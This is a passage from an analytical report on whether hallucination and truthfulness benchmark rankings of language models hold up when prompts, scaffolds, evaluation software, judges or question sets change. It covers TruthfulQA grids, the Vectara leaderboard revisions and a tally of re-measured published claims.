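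### How large the gaps were

A reversal in this grid can be tiny, because Li and colleagues count any difference in score and one question out of 295 is worth 0.34 points. They don't report how many reversals would remain if they counted only leads of, say, three points or more.

The paper's appendix shows roughly how far apart the models scored in the four configurations above. With the bare question and free-text scoring, each model led the next by at least 15 points, so Yi was at least 30 points ahead of Qwen. In the other three configurations, the gaps between neighbouring models were mostly between two and eight points, and Qwen and Yi tied on one subset of the questions.

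With 295 questions, gaps of two to eight points are hard to distinguish from chance. If exactly one of two models is right on 30% of the questions, the 95% interval for the gap between them is about ±6 points. If this happens on half of the questions, the interval is about ±8 points. Most of these small leads are therefore weak evidence of which model would do better on new questions.

Sampling chance doesn't explain all of the instability. The questions were the same in every configuration, so a 30-point lead for Yi over Qwen that vanishes with a different prompt must come mainly from the prompt. But Qwen's lowest score, 14%, is below what random guessing would normally achieve on a test with four or five options, so at least one configuration probably measured a mismatch between Qwen and the format more than truthfulness. An evaluator who looked at the answers might have rejected that configuration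 as a poor measurement instead of including it as a defensible alternative.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the rankings depended on the choice of questions. They scored the four configurations on three random subsets, each with 80% of the 295 questions, and the rankings stayed the same apart from the tie. This is a weak test because the subsets overlap heavily, so their scores vary less than half as much as scores on fresh samples of the same size would.

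The models were also small, similar in size and old by the standards of late 2026. To save memory, Li and colleagues ran them in a compressed form that stored each parameter in four bits. Compression doesn't seem to explain the results, because uncompressed versions gave the same ranking in 17 of 18 configurations across the five benchmarks, and the exception was not on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the larger versions of Qwen and Yi varied more across the four configurations than the smaller ones did. The range of Qwen's scores grew from 49 points with 7 billion parameters to 63 with 32 billion, and Yi's grew from 22 points with 9 billion to 28 with 34 billion. On three of the other benchmarks, the larger models' scores hardly varied.

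None of this shows how often a leading model would swap places with another. The three models averaged 52%, 54% and 59% on TruthfulQA across the grid, and rankings reverse most easily when scores are this close.

### The same test in three software packages

An evaluator can also change the result unintentionally by running the test in a different software package. Li and colleagues tested an uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B in three widely used packages, each with a temperature of zero, no worked examples and 300 TruthfulQA questions.

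| Package | How it finds the model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Compares the probabilities of the full answers | 46.0% |
| HELM | Joins question and answers in one text, then ranks the answers by probability | 61.7% |
| Inspect AI | Compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D | 67.7% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 21.7 points, three times the gap between the best and worst of the three models' averages in the main grid. Each package drew its own sample of questions, which could explain the six-point difference between HELM and Inspect AI but not the full 21.7 points. The packages also word and format the prompt differently, and Li and colleagues could not separate these causes without rewriting the tests inside each package.

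The experiment tested only one model with the packages, so it doesn't show whether switching packages would change a ranking. But its results are reason enough not to compare TruthfulQA scores from different packages. Someone who took model A's score from lm-evaluation-harness and model B's from Inspect AI could easily conclude that B is better when the software caused the difference.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, which had reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU. The difference came from the software that ran the test.

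### Six leading models on TruthfulQA

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied the February 2026 versions of six more capable models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. He preregistered the main experiment, which produced 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks. One was TruthfulQA, with all 817 of its questions. The other three test social bias, the tendency to agree with the user's opinions, and whether models refuse the right requests.

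He was mainly interested in scaffolds, programs that call a model one or more times and turn its output into a final answer. He compared a direct question with three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, one copy of the model criticises another copy's answer. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

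Scaffolds changed the results on TruthfulQA, although Gringras had predicted that they would make no difference. On average, the models answered 83.5% of questions correctly when asked directly, 84.4% with ReAct, 87.6% with the critic and 64.2% with map-reduce.

When the model split a question into parts for map-reduce, it almost always left out the answer options, so it worked on an open-ended question until the last step. Gringras tested a version that passed the options along to the parts, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA and the bias benchmark. This version recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. Much of the apparent loss of truthfulness therefore probably came from an accidental change in the question format.

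In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the six models 300 of the TruthfulQA questions, both directly and through each of three chains of four calls. The chains differed in how strongly their instructions pressed the model to check for misconceptions. He used the results to study the effect of the instructions, but they also show whether the models' ranking changes between these conditions.

| Model | Direct question | Minimal instructions | Moderate | Aggressive |
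|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.7% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 83.7% | 79.7% | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.0% | 79.3% | 82.7% | 87.7% |

The first three models keep their order in every column, and 13 of the 15 pairs never reverse. The other two pairs, DeepSeek with Mistral and DeepSeek with Llama 4, each have a reversal share of 0.25. Llama 4's lead over DeepSeek in the third column comes from one question, and DeepSeek's lead over Mistral in the last column comes from five, so both leads could be due to chance.

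This ranking is much more stable than the one in the grid of small models, partly because the models' scores are further apart. With a direct question, 29 points separate the first from the last. Gringras also varied fewer things, since the answers were always multiple-choice and he scored them all the same way.

Larger changes could still alter which model ranked first. On the full set of questions, Opus lost 24.7 points under map-reduce, while Gemini's scores on any one benchmark varied by at most 12.8 points across the scaffolds. Opus must therefore have fallen behind Gemini, although it had led by about six points on the 300 direct questions. Whether this counts against the claim that Opus is more truthful depends on how the model is used. The result matters to a company that runs its models inside such a scaffold, but not to a person who types questions into a chatbot.

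### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

To measure the effect of the format directly, Gringras gave five of the models the same questions with and without a list of answers. On TruthfulQA, they scored 79.3% with the list and 85.0% without it. This is consistent with the false options leading the models to wrong answers, since those options include the popular misconceptions that the benchmark tests for.

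However, the comparison used only 30 TruthfulQA questions. Each model answered every question twice in each format, once directly and once through a simple scaffold. This produced 300 answers per format, but answers to the same question are not independent. For a control test with ten questions and similar scores, Gringras calculated a difference of −1 point, with a 95% interval from −16 to +15. If TruthfulQA's questions vary about as much, the interval for 30 of them would be roughly ±9 points around the difference of 5.7, which would include zero.

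The two formats were also scored differently. A program extracted the letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models knew no more. On MMLU, however, scores were higher for multiple-choice answers (85.4%) than for open-ended ones (76.2%), so neither format is consistently easier.

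Gringras doesn't break the TruthfulQA comparison down by model, but he does for the test of agreement with the user's opinions. On that test, changing the format reversed the order of the top two models. GPT-5.2 resisted agreeing in 57% of multiple-choice answers and Opus in 42%. In open-ended answers, Opus resisted in 75% and GPT-5.2 in 60%. Each model leads by 15 points in one of the formats, which is too large a gap for a few answers to reverse.

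Evaluators of hallucination should treat the test format as part of what they are measuring, because recognising a true statement and producing one are different abilities. A multiple-choice ranking is direct evidence only of recognition, whereas most people use chatbots to write answers.

### Which conclusions held across the specification curves

Gringras preregistered a list of 29 analysis choices and planned to run between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications, but ran two smaller specification curves. The main curve has 18 specifications, which combine three choices of benchmarks, three choices of models and two ways of handling answers that the program couldn't read. A more exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384.

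These curves test how the scaffolds affect scores, not how the models rank. Map-reduce lowered scores in all 18 specifications of the main curve, with odds ratios between 0.51 and 0.73. In the broader curve, it lowered scores in 249 of the 256 specifications that involve it, and the decrease was significant in 233.

The agreement among the 18 is weaker evidence than it looks, because no specification in the main curve left out TruthfulQA, where the loss was largest. Judging by Gringras's figures for each benchmark, leaving it out would have reduced the average loss from 7.3 points to between one and two. The specifications that didn't use all four benchmarks left out either the test of agreement with the user or the test of refusals. Map-reduce barely changed the average score on the first test and improved it on the second, so leaving out either one could only make the harm look greater.

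The results for the critic were less stable. In the main analysis, it lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the two-point margin that Gringras had defined in advance as negligible. In the broader curve, however, 74% of its specifications showed a significant improvement. Without Opus, the small losses from both the critic and ReAct were no longer significant. Neither seems to have much effect on average, though both can matter for a particular model and benchmark.

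The largest disagreement came from replacing the judge. An earlier version of the paper departed from the preregistered plan by using a program that looked for typical phrases to detect refusals. Gringras later rescored the answers with Gemini 3 Flash and compared five exploratory findings. The keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, DeepSeek's score on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points under a scaffold when the keyword program judged the answers, but rose by 3.6 when Gemini did. The share of intermediate steps judged to leak harmful information was 39.3% with the keyword program and 4.4% with Gemini.

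None of these five findings concerned TruthfulQA, where answers are letters, but hallucination benchmarks face a similar problem when they have to recognise abstentions. A program that searches for "I don't know" would miss abstentions worded differently, and would wrongly count responses that include the phrase but then answer anyway. The keyword program also illustrates that some alternatives don't belong in a grid. Its agreement with the language model was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A second language model, Opus, agreed with the first at 0.86.

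### Errors shared by every configuration

Both studies also found programming errors that no specification curve would have revealed. In a side experiment, Gringras's program searched each answer for a single capital letter and mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer. This penalised software that wrote full sentences and widened the gap between two products from 15 points to 48. He found the error by reading the answers.

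Li and colleagues found that an early version of their program cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the question when the prompt contained many worked examples. They fixed this and seven other faults and reran everything. Scores changed by up to 51 points, and Yi's changed the most on average. Before the fix, the bug's effect would have looked like evidence that rankings depend on the number of examples.

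Even a correct rule for reading answers can raise one model's score much more than the others'. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, so Gringras's program takes the last answer in each reply instead of the first. This raised Llama 4's score on the bias benchmark from 76.7% to 93.0% in one test and barely changed the other models' scores. With a direct question, the six models scored within seven points of each other on that benchmark, so the wrong rule would have put Llama 4 far behind the rest for reasons unrelated to bias.

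### Grids with other models and benchmarks

No published study seems to have varied several choices at once on a hallucination benchmark with the leading models of late 2026. The closest studies either don't use a hallucination benchmark or don't vary several choices at once.

Yorke's experiment on Arena-Hard, the set of coding and mathematics prompts, tested all eight combinations of two sets of judging criteria, two output formats (reasoning first, or only a verdict) and the presence or absence of a task description. The judge compared GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini, and a score above 50 means that GPT-4.1 mini is ahead. GPT-4.1 mini was ahead in all four setups in which the judge reasoned first, with average scores from 53.0 to 53.9. In the four setups that asked only for a verdict, o3-mini was ahead, with average scores from 49.4 to 49.9.

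The reversal share is therefore 0.5, the maximum, and one choice accounts for all of it. But o3-mini's leads are all under one point. If a win requires a lead of at least one point, GPT-4.1 mini wins four setups and the other four are ties. Individual verdicts were much less stable, as only 26% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used somewhat newer models but varied only the wording of the judge's prompt. Four models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, answered questions from SQuAD v2, which asks about a given passage and so resembles a faithfulness test. Across five paraphrases of the judge's prompt, Kendall's tau averaged 0.18, so the ranking was far less stable than the one Zhang found on safety questions, where tau averaged 0.89. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. The four models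 may have had nearly equal scores on SQuAD v2, in which case small changes in score could reorder them. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the ranking of the same four models never changed.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) also varied only one kind of choice, the prompt. It covered several hallucination benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and reports "severe multiplicity", meaning that equally reasonable prompts gave conflicting results.

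### Disclosure cards and shared result formats

One response is to publish the configuration along with the score. Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card for each model and benchmark. It lists the prompt, sampling settings, number of examples and scoring method, and the lowest, average and highest scores across a stated grid. It also includes how stable the ranking is among a stated set of models, and which choices the evaluator did not vary. Gringras proposes a scorecard that shows a model's results for every combination of benchmark and scaffold, with a note on whether the evaluation was preregistered. He deliberately leaves out an overall score.

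Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format and a public database, which by May 2026 held more than 200,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks. Each record lists who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and whether a higher score is better. It can also include the model's answer to every question. The database accepts incomplete records but marks unknown settings as missing. Nobody can quietly overwrite a record, and when two results conflict, as they do for LLaMA 65B, both stay visible.

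According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, model providers had stated the temperature for less than 25% of the results in the database and the serving platform for only 2%. Companies can still withhold these details, but readers can now see that they are missing.

Complete records would let readers see when two scores came from different packages. If the records included the answers to each question, readers could also apply another scoring rule or test whether a gap between scores is larger than chance would explain. But a list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. Li and colleagues compared three packages with the same nominal settings, and the 21.7-point spread came mostly from details inside the software. The record should therefore also include the exact version of the package and the full text that the model received.

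Disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing a favourable configuration. An evaluator could fill in every field truthfully while reporting probability scores to promote Mistral or free-text scores to promote Yi. Even the fields about stability might not reveal this. If an evaluator promoting Mistral defined the grid as the 12 probability configurations, the card would correctly show that the ranking never changed.

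Li and colleagues acknowledge that a claimant can game the card in this way, and they suggest that someone else should govern the card when it is used for official purposes. They partly followed this advice by fixing their list of configurations in a dated record, but they chose which pairs of models to highlight after seeing the results. A public database has the same limitation, because it contains only the runs people submit.

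## Published claims that were measured again

The experiments described so far varied an evaluator's choices on purpose. Evaluators also change their choices during routine benchmarking. For example, a company replaces the articles in its benchmark, a testing firm switches to a newer judge, or a university tests models that their developer has already tested. Some published claims that one model hallucinates less than another are measured again this way.

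### Choosing the claims

Each of the seven claims below names two models and has a second result for the same pair, except one, whose second result covers only later versions. The claims are not a random sample. They come from benchmarks that publish figures for individual models, which excludes claims without numbers. Popular models were more likely to be included because more evaluators test them, and conflicting results were easier to notice than matching ones.

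Two of the seven claims are OpenAI's statements about its own models. Puneet Anand, who collected developers' self-reported hallucination figures, notes that OpenAI publishes more of them than its peers, so its claims are easier to check. The newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family, are missing. Other evaluators have had little time to check their developers' claims.

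### Vectara's new articles

In November 2025, Vectara rebuilt its ranking of how faithfully models summarise documents. Vectara said the leading models had scored so similarly on the old ranking that they were hard to tell apart. The old test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. The new one has 7,731 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and Vectara classes about half of the articles as highly complex.

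The new ranking put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, first with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. In the old ranking, recorded in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025) on 12 August, 43 entries had lower rates than Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite rose partly because Vectara did not retest older models that it thought few people still used.

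Five models clearly appear both in the August table and in the text of the November announcement.

| Model | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May update) | above 10% |

The announcement says only that four of the five models exceed 10%, so the order of those four is unknown, but Flash-Lite can still be compared with each of them. It was ahead of Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 in August and stayed ahead. It was behind gpt-oss-120b and the high-effort version of GPT-5 in August but is now ahead of both. Two of the four pairs have therefore inverted, assuming that "GPT-5" in the announcement means the high-effort version.

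The inversion between GPT-5 and Flash-Lite is more convincing than the one between gpt-oss-120b and Flash-Lite. According to Vectara's description of the old method, the company calculated the rates from the 831 documents that every model had summarised. The half-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and Flash-Lite therefore came from about four summaries. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the old ranking did not establish which of the two was better. GPT-5 had about 12 flagged summaries and Flash-Lite about 24. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in ten, so GPT-5's lead on the old documents was probably real.

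On the new test, some models' rates rose much more than others'. Flash-Lite's rate rose by 0.4 points, while gpt-oss-120b's rose by at least 7.6 points and high-effort GPT-5's by at least 8.6.

### Why the cause is unclear

Vectara changed the prompt as well as the articles. In the old prompt, it asked for a concise summary "covering the core pieces of information described". In the new one, it tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the original's length, and supplies a sentence for declining if the text is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara calls the difference slight, but each of these instructions could affect some models more than others. For example, a model that tends to add background gains more from the ban on outside knowledge than one that never does.

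The 20% length limit also allows summaries of several thousand words for very long new articles, whereas most models in the August table averaged between 60 and 120 words. Because Vectara scores each summary as a whole, a model that writes more has more chances to make a mistake. Part of the gap between Flash-Lite and the reasoning models could reflect how much they wrote. The first way to check this would be to compare the summary lengths that Vectara publishes.

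The judge seems to have changed too. The August table came from HHEM-2.1, and the November announcement mentions Vectara's commercial classifier without a version number. *hallucination-leaderboard*, a May 2026 profile of Vectara's repository by the software agency DEV.co, names HHEM-2.3. The switch most likely came with the new articles, though it could have come later.

Vectara also changed the denominator. It used to compare models on the documents that all of them had summarised, but it now calculates each model's rate from the articles that model summarised. A model that declines the hardest articles is therefore measured on an easier set. The 95% answer-rate cut-off for the list of the 25 best models limits this advantage. Some models near the top of the August table, such as Kimi K2 with an answer rate of 89.5%, would not have qualified.

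So much changed at once that nobody can tell from the two tables why GPT-5 fell behind. Vectara's figures show that models hallucinate more on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally more on long articles than on short ones. But Vectara got all of those results with the new prompt, so they don't show how the same models would have done with the old one.

Separating the causes would take four runs per model, covering the old and new articles under the old and new prompts, with both versions of HHEM scoring every summary. Vectara could do part of this without generating new summaries, because it published the ones behind its old ranking and could run HHEM-2.3 on them. If GPT-5 stayed ahead of Flash-Lite on those summaries, the new judge alone could not explain the reversal.

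### Claims that need a version number

Vectara also claimed, in the title of an article, that DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3. R1 is a reasoning model built on V3, so the comparison suggested that training a model to reason could make it less faithful. In the August table, the original R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3% and the original V3 had 3.9%, a difference of more than 80 summaries.

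DeepSeek then updated both models. In the same table, with the same documents and judge, the rate is 7.7% for the updated R1 and 8.0% for the updated V3, a difference of two or three summaries. In the November ranking, R1 was above 10%, while DeepSeek V3.2, an even later version, was close behind Flash-Lite.

None of these results retests the original pair, so none contradicts the original claim. But they do undermine the more general claim that readers would take from the title, that R1 hallucinates more than V3. This was true of the first versions by a wide margin, but within months it no longer held for the newer versions DeepSeek had released. Rates for other models in the table also differ by version. An experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 had a rate of 1.1%, and a preview from June had 2.6%.

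### AA-Omniscience without its easiest questions

Artificial Analysis changed its factual recall test in two steps, which makes the effects easier to separate. On 6 August 2026 it replaced the judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna, in an update that also changed the judges of two other tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October it released version 1.1, which dropped "saturated" questions, those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. The test now has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, down from 6,000 at launch.

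After the first step, most models' scores on the company's overall Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. That index averages many tests, and in a later version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%. At that weight, a model's accuracy could change by nearly ten points and move the index by less than one. So the stable index is weak evidence that the hallucination ranking stayed the same under the new judge.

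After the second step, most models scored lower, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new question set and not to any decline in the models. Whether such a revision changes the ranking depends on which models had answered the removed questions correctly. In the table's hypothetical example, an evaluator removes 400 of 1,000 questions. Models A and B had answered all 400 correctly, while model C had answered 350 correctly and 50 wrongly.

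| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong, 1,000 questions | 700 and 200 | 680 and 230 | 600 and 200 |
| Net score | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Right and wrong, 600 questions | 300 and 200 | 280 and 230 | 250 and 150 |
| Net score | 17 | 8 | 17 |

All three scores fall. A stays ahead of B, and the gap between them grows from five points to more than eight because the same raw difference of 50 points is now divided by 600 instead of 1,000. The wider gap is not stronger evidence that A is better than B, since the margin of error grows by the same factor. C, however, catches up with A because the revision deleted 50 of C's wrong answers and none of A's. Removing easy questions can therefore help weaker models relative to stronger ones.

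Dropping questions that a model got right does not change its conditional hallucination rate, which is calculated only from the other questions. A's rate is 200/300, or 67%, before and after. For strong models, this rate should therefore be easier to compare across the two versions than accuracy or the net score, although the change of judge could still affect the comparison.

Artificial Analysis also compared the public questions in version 1.1 with the ones it keeps private. The correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, mentioned earlier, is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on which of the questions an evaluator uses. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had trained their models on the public answers, those scores would probably be higher, so leaked answers don't seem to be inflating scores in general.

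Even with a correlation this high, models with similar scores could rank differently on the public and private questions. The correlation depends partly on how widely the models' scores are spread, and the 86 models probably ranged from very weak to very strong. If their net scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 would be compatible with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for the difference between a model's public and private scores. The top three entries in December 2026 are three effort settings of Claude Fable 5.2, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so their order could easily differ between the two sets of questions.

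The correlation also compares two sets of questions under one prompt and one judge, so it does not show what would happen if the prompt or the judge changed. Nor does it compare the old version with the new one.

SimpleQA, another benchmark, provides a second measurement with different questions and a different prompt. Grok 4 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 in the launch results of Jackson and colleagues but slightly more on SimpleQA, so the ranking reversed on the same kind of task. The prompt is a plausible cause, since only Jackson and colleagues encouraged the models to admit ignorance, and Grok 4 may have responded more to this. But the difference in questions could also have contributed.

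### OpenAI's claims about its own models

Developers usually publish hallucination results when they release a model, and most of these results favour the new model. A well-known exception came in April 2025, when OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, an in-house test of facts about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. Which model is better therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised.

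Outsiders can't repeat PersonQA because it is an in-house test. The nearest independent result is Vectara's August 2025 table, which gives hallucination rates of 6.8% for o3 and 2.4% for o1. The difference is about 37 summaries, far too many to be due to chance. This agrees with the PersonQA result, although PersonQA tests factual recall and Vectara tests faithfulness. The agreement makes it more believable that o3 generally tended to say too much, but it doesn't confirm the recall figures.

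OpenAI's claims for GPT-5 were more favourable. Its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows results on three sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers, and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows the same test with web access. The results for four of the models are below, assuming the bars follow the order of the legend, read down its columns.

| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
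|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking, no browsing | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3, no browsing | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini, no browsing | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o, no browsing | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 thinking, browsing | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3, browsing | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini, browsing | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

GPT-5 with reasoning beats o3 by a factor of at least five in all six comparisons. An independent ranking by the University of Hong Kong (HKU) also puts it ahead, with a score of 72 against 49 for avoiding factual hallucinations, where higher is better. HKU uses a different scale, so its scores can't show whether the gap was as large as OpenAI found. On Vectara's old documents, which test faithfulness, the high-effort version of GPT-5 hallucinated about a fifth as often as o3, at 1.4% against 6.8%.

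The claim that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models is well supported when the earlier model is o3 but unclear when it is GPT-4o. Without browsing, GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 with reasoning on both LongFact sets and worse on FActScore. GPT-5's faster main model was marginally ahead of GPT-4o on one of the three sets and behind on the other two. On Vectara's old documents, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, about the same as GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and well below the 4.9% for GPT-5 at minimal effort. However, HKU scored the automatic version of GPT-5 at 68 on factual questions and GPT-4o at 53.

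The charts also show that the ranking of o3 and o4-mini depends on whether the models can browse. Without browsing, o3 did better on two of the three sets, including FActScore, where it led by 13.5 points. With browsing, o4-mini did better on all three. Both results can be correct, because with a search tool the test measures how well a model uses what it finds rather than what it remembers. The second chart is more relevant to a customer whose product includes web search.

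### Same task or different task

Two rankings can conflict because they measure different kinds of hallucination, not because one failed to replicate the other. HKU, for example, tested the same models on two kinds. On factual questions, Grok 4 scored 71 and o3 scored 49. On what HKU calls faithful hallucination, Grok 4 scored 80 and o3 scored 100. HKU's final score averages the two results, so the models nearly tie despite their opposite strengths, with 76 for Grok 4 and 75 for o3.

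Gemini 3 Pro is a similar case. It missed Vectara's top 25 but did best of the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, a result that doesn't refute Vectara's.

Conflicts between two tests of faithfulness are more troubling. In Vectara's August table, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, against 6.8% for o3. On HKU's faithfulness test, o3 had a perfect score of 100 and GPT-4o had 80. Ten models appear on both lists in matching or similar versions. Leaving out ties, 17 to 21 of the 35 pairs of models are in opposite order, about as many as one would expect from two unrelated rankings. The exact number depends on which versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 one uses.

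Some of this may be chance. All of HKU's faithfulness scores are multiples of four, as they would be on a test with 25 equally weighted questions. If so, the gap between o3 and GPT-4o comes from five questions, and five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. Errors by Vectara's judge may also contribute, because an earlier ranking based on HHEM matched human annotators poorly. The two tests may also measure different things under the same name. A model that answers questions only from a given text can still add a harmless detail to a summary, which Vectara's classifier might flag.

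### Counting the outcomes

The table lists the seven claims. In each, the model named first supposedly hallucinates less. All figures are hallucination rates or shares of wrong answers, except HKU's, which are scores where higher is better.

| Claim | First result | Second result | What differed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4 | Vectara, August 2025: 2.9%, 4.8% | Vectara, November 2025: 3.3%, above 10% | Articles, prompt, probably judge | Held |
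| GPT-5 (high), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Vectara, August 2025: 1.4%, 2.9% | Vectara, November 2025: above 10%, 3.3% | Articles, prompt, probably judge | Reversed |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | Vectara, original versions: 3.9%, 14.3% | Vectara, updated versions: 8.0%, 7.7% | Models | Not comparable |
| GPT-4o, o3 | Vectara, August 2025: 1.5%, 6.8% | HKU, faithfulness: 80, 100 | Whole test | Reversed |
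| Grok 4, GPT-5 | AA-Omniscience: 39%, 49% | SimpleQA: 47%, 44% | Questions, prompt, judge, reasoning settings | Reversed |
| GPT-5 (thinking), o3 | OpenAI, FActScore without browsing: 3.7%, 24.2% | HKU, factual: 72, 49 | Whole test | Held |
| o1, o3 | OpenAI, PersonQA: 16%, 33% | Vectara, August 2025: 2.4%, 6.8% | Kind of task | Not comparable, same direction |

Of the seven claims, two held, three reversed, and two had no comparable second measurement. None is listed as holding with a smaller gap, partly because the second measurement often used a different scale, on which the size of the gap has no clear meaning.

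This count isn't enough to estimate how often published claims fail. Even if the five comparable claims were a random sample, three reversals out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The claims also aren't independent, because Vectara's August table supplies a result for five of the seven, and five involve GPT-5 or o3.

The count also depends on decisions that another author could have made differently. Including the comparison between gpt-oss-120b and Flash-Lite would have added a fourth reversal, although their original gap was only about four summaries. Including the comparison between Flash-Lite and DeepSeek R1 would have added a third claim that held. Two of the three reversals are doubtful. One depends on the assumption that Vectara retested GPT-5 on high effort, and the other on the assumption that HKU and Vectara mean the same thing by faithfulness.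 Without those two, the count would be two claims that held and one that reversed.
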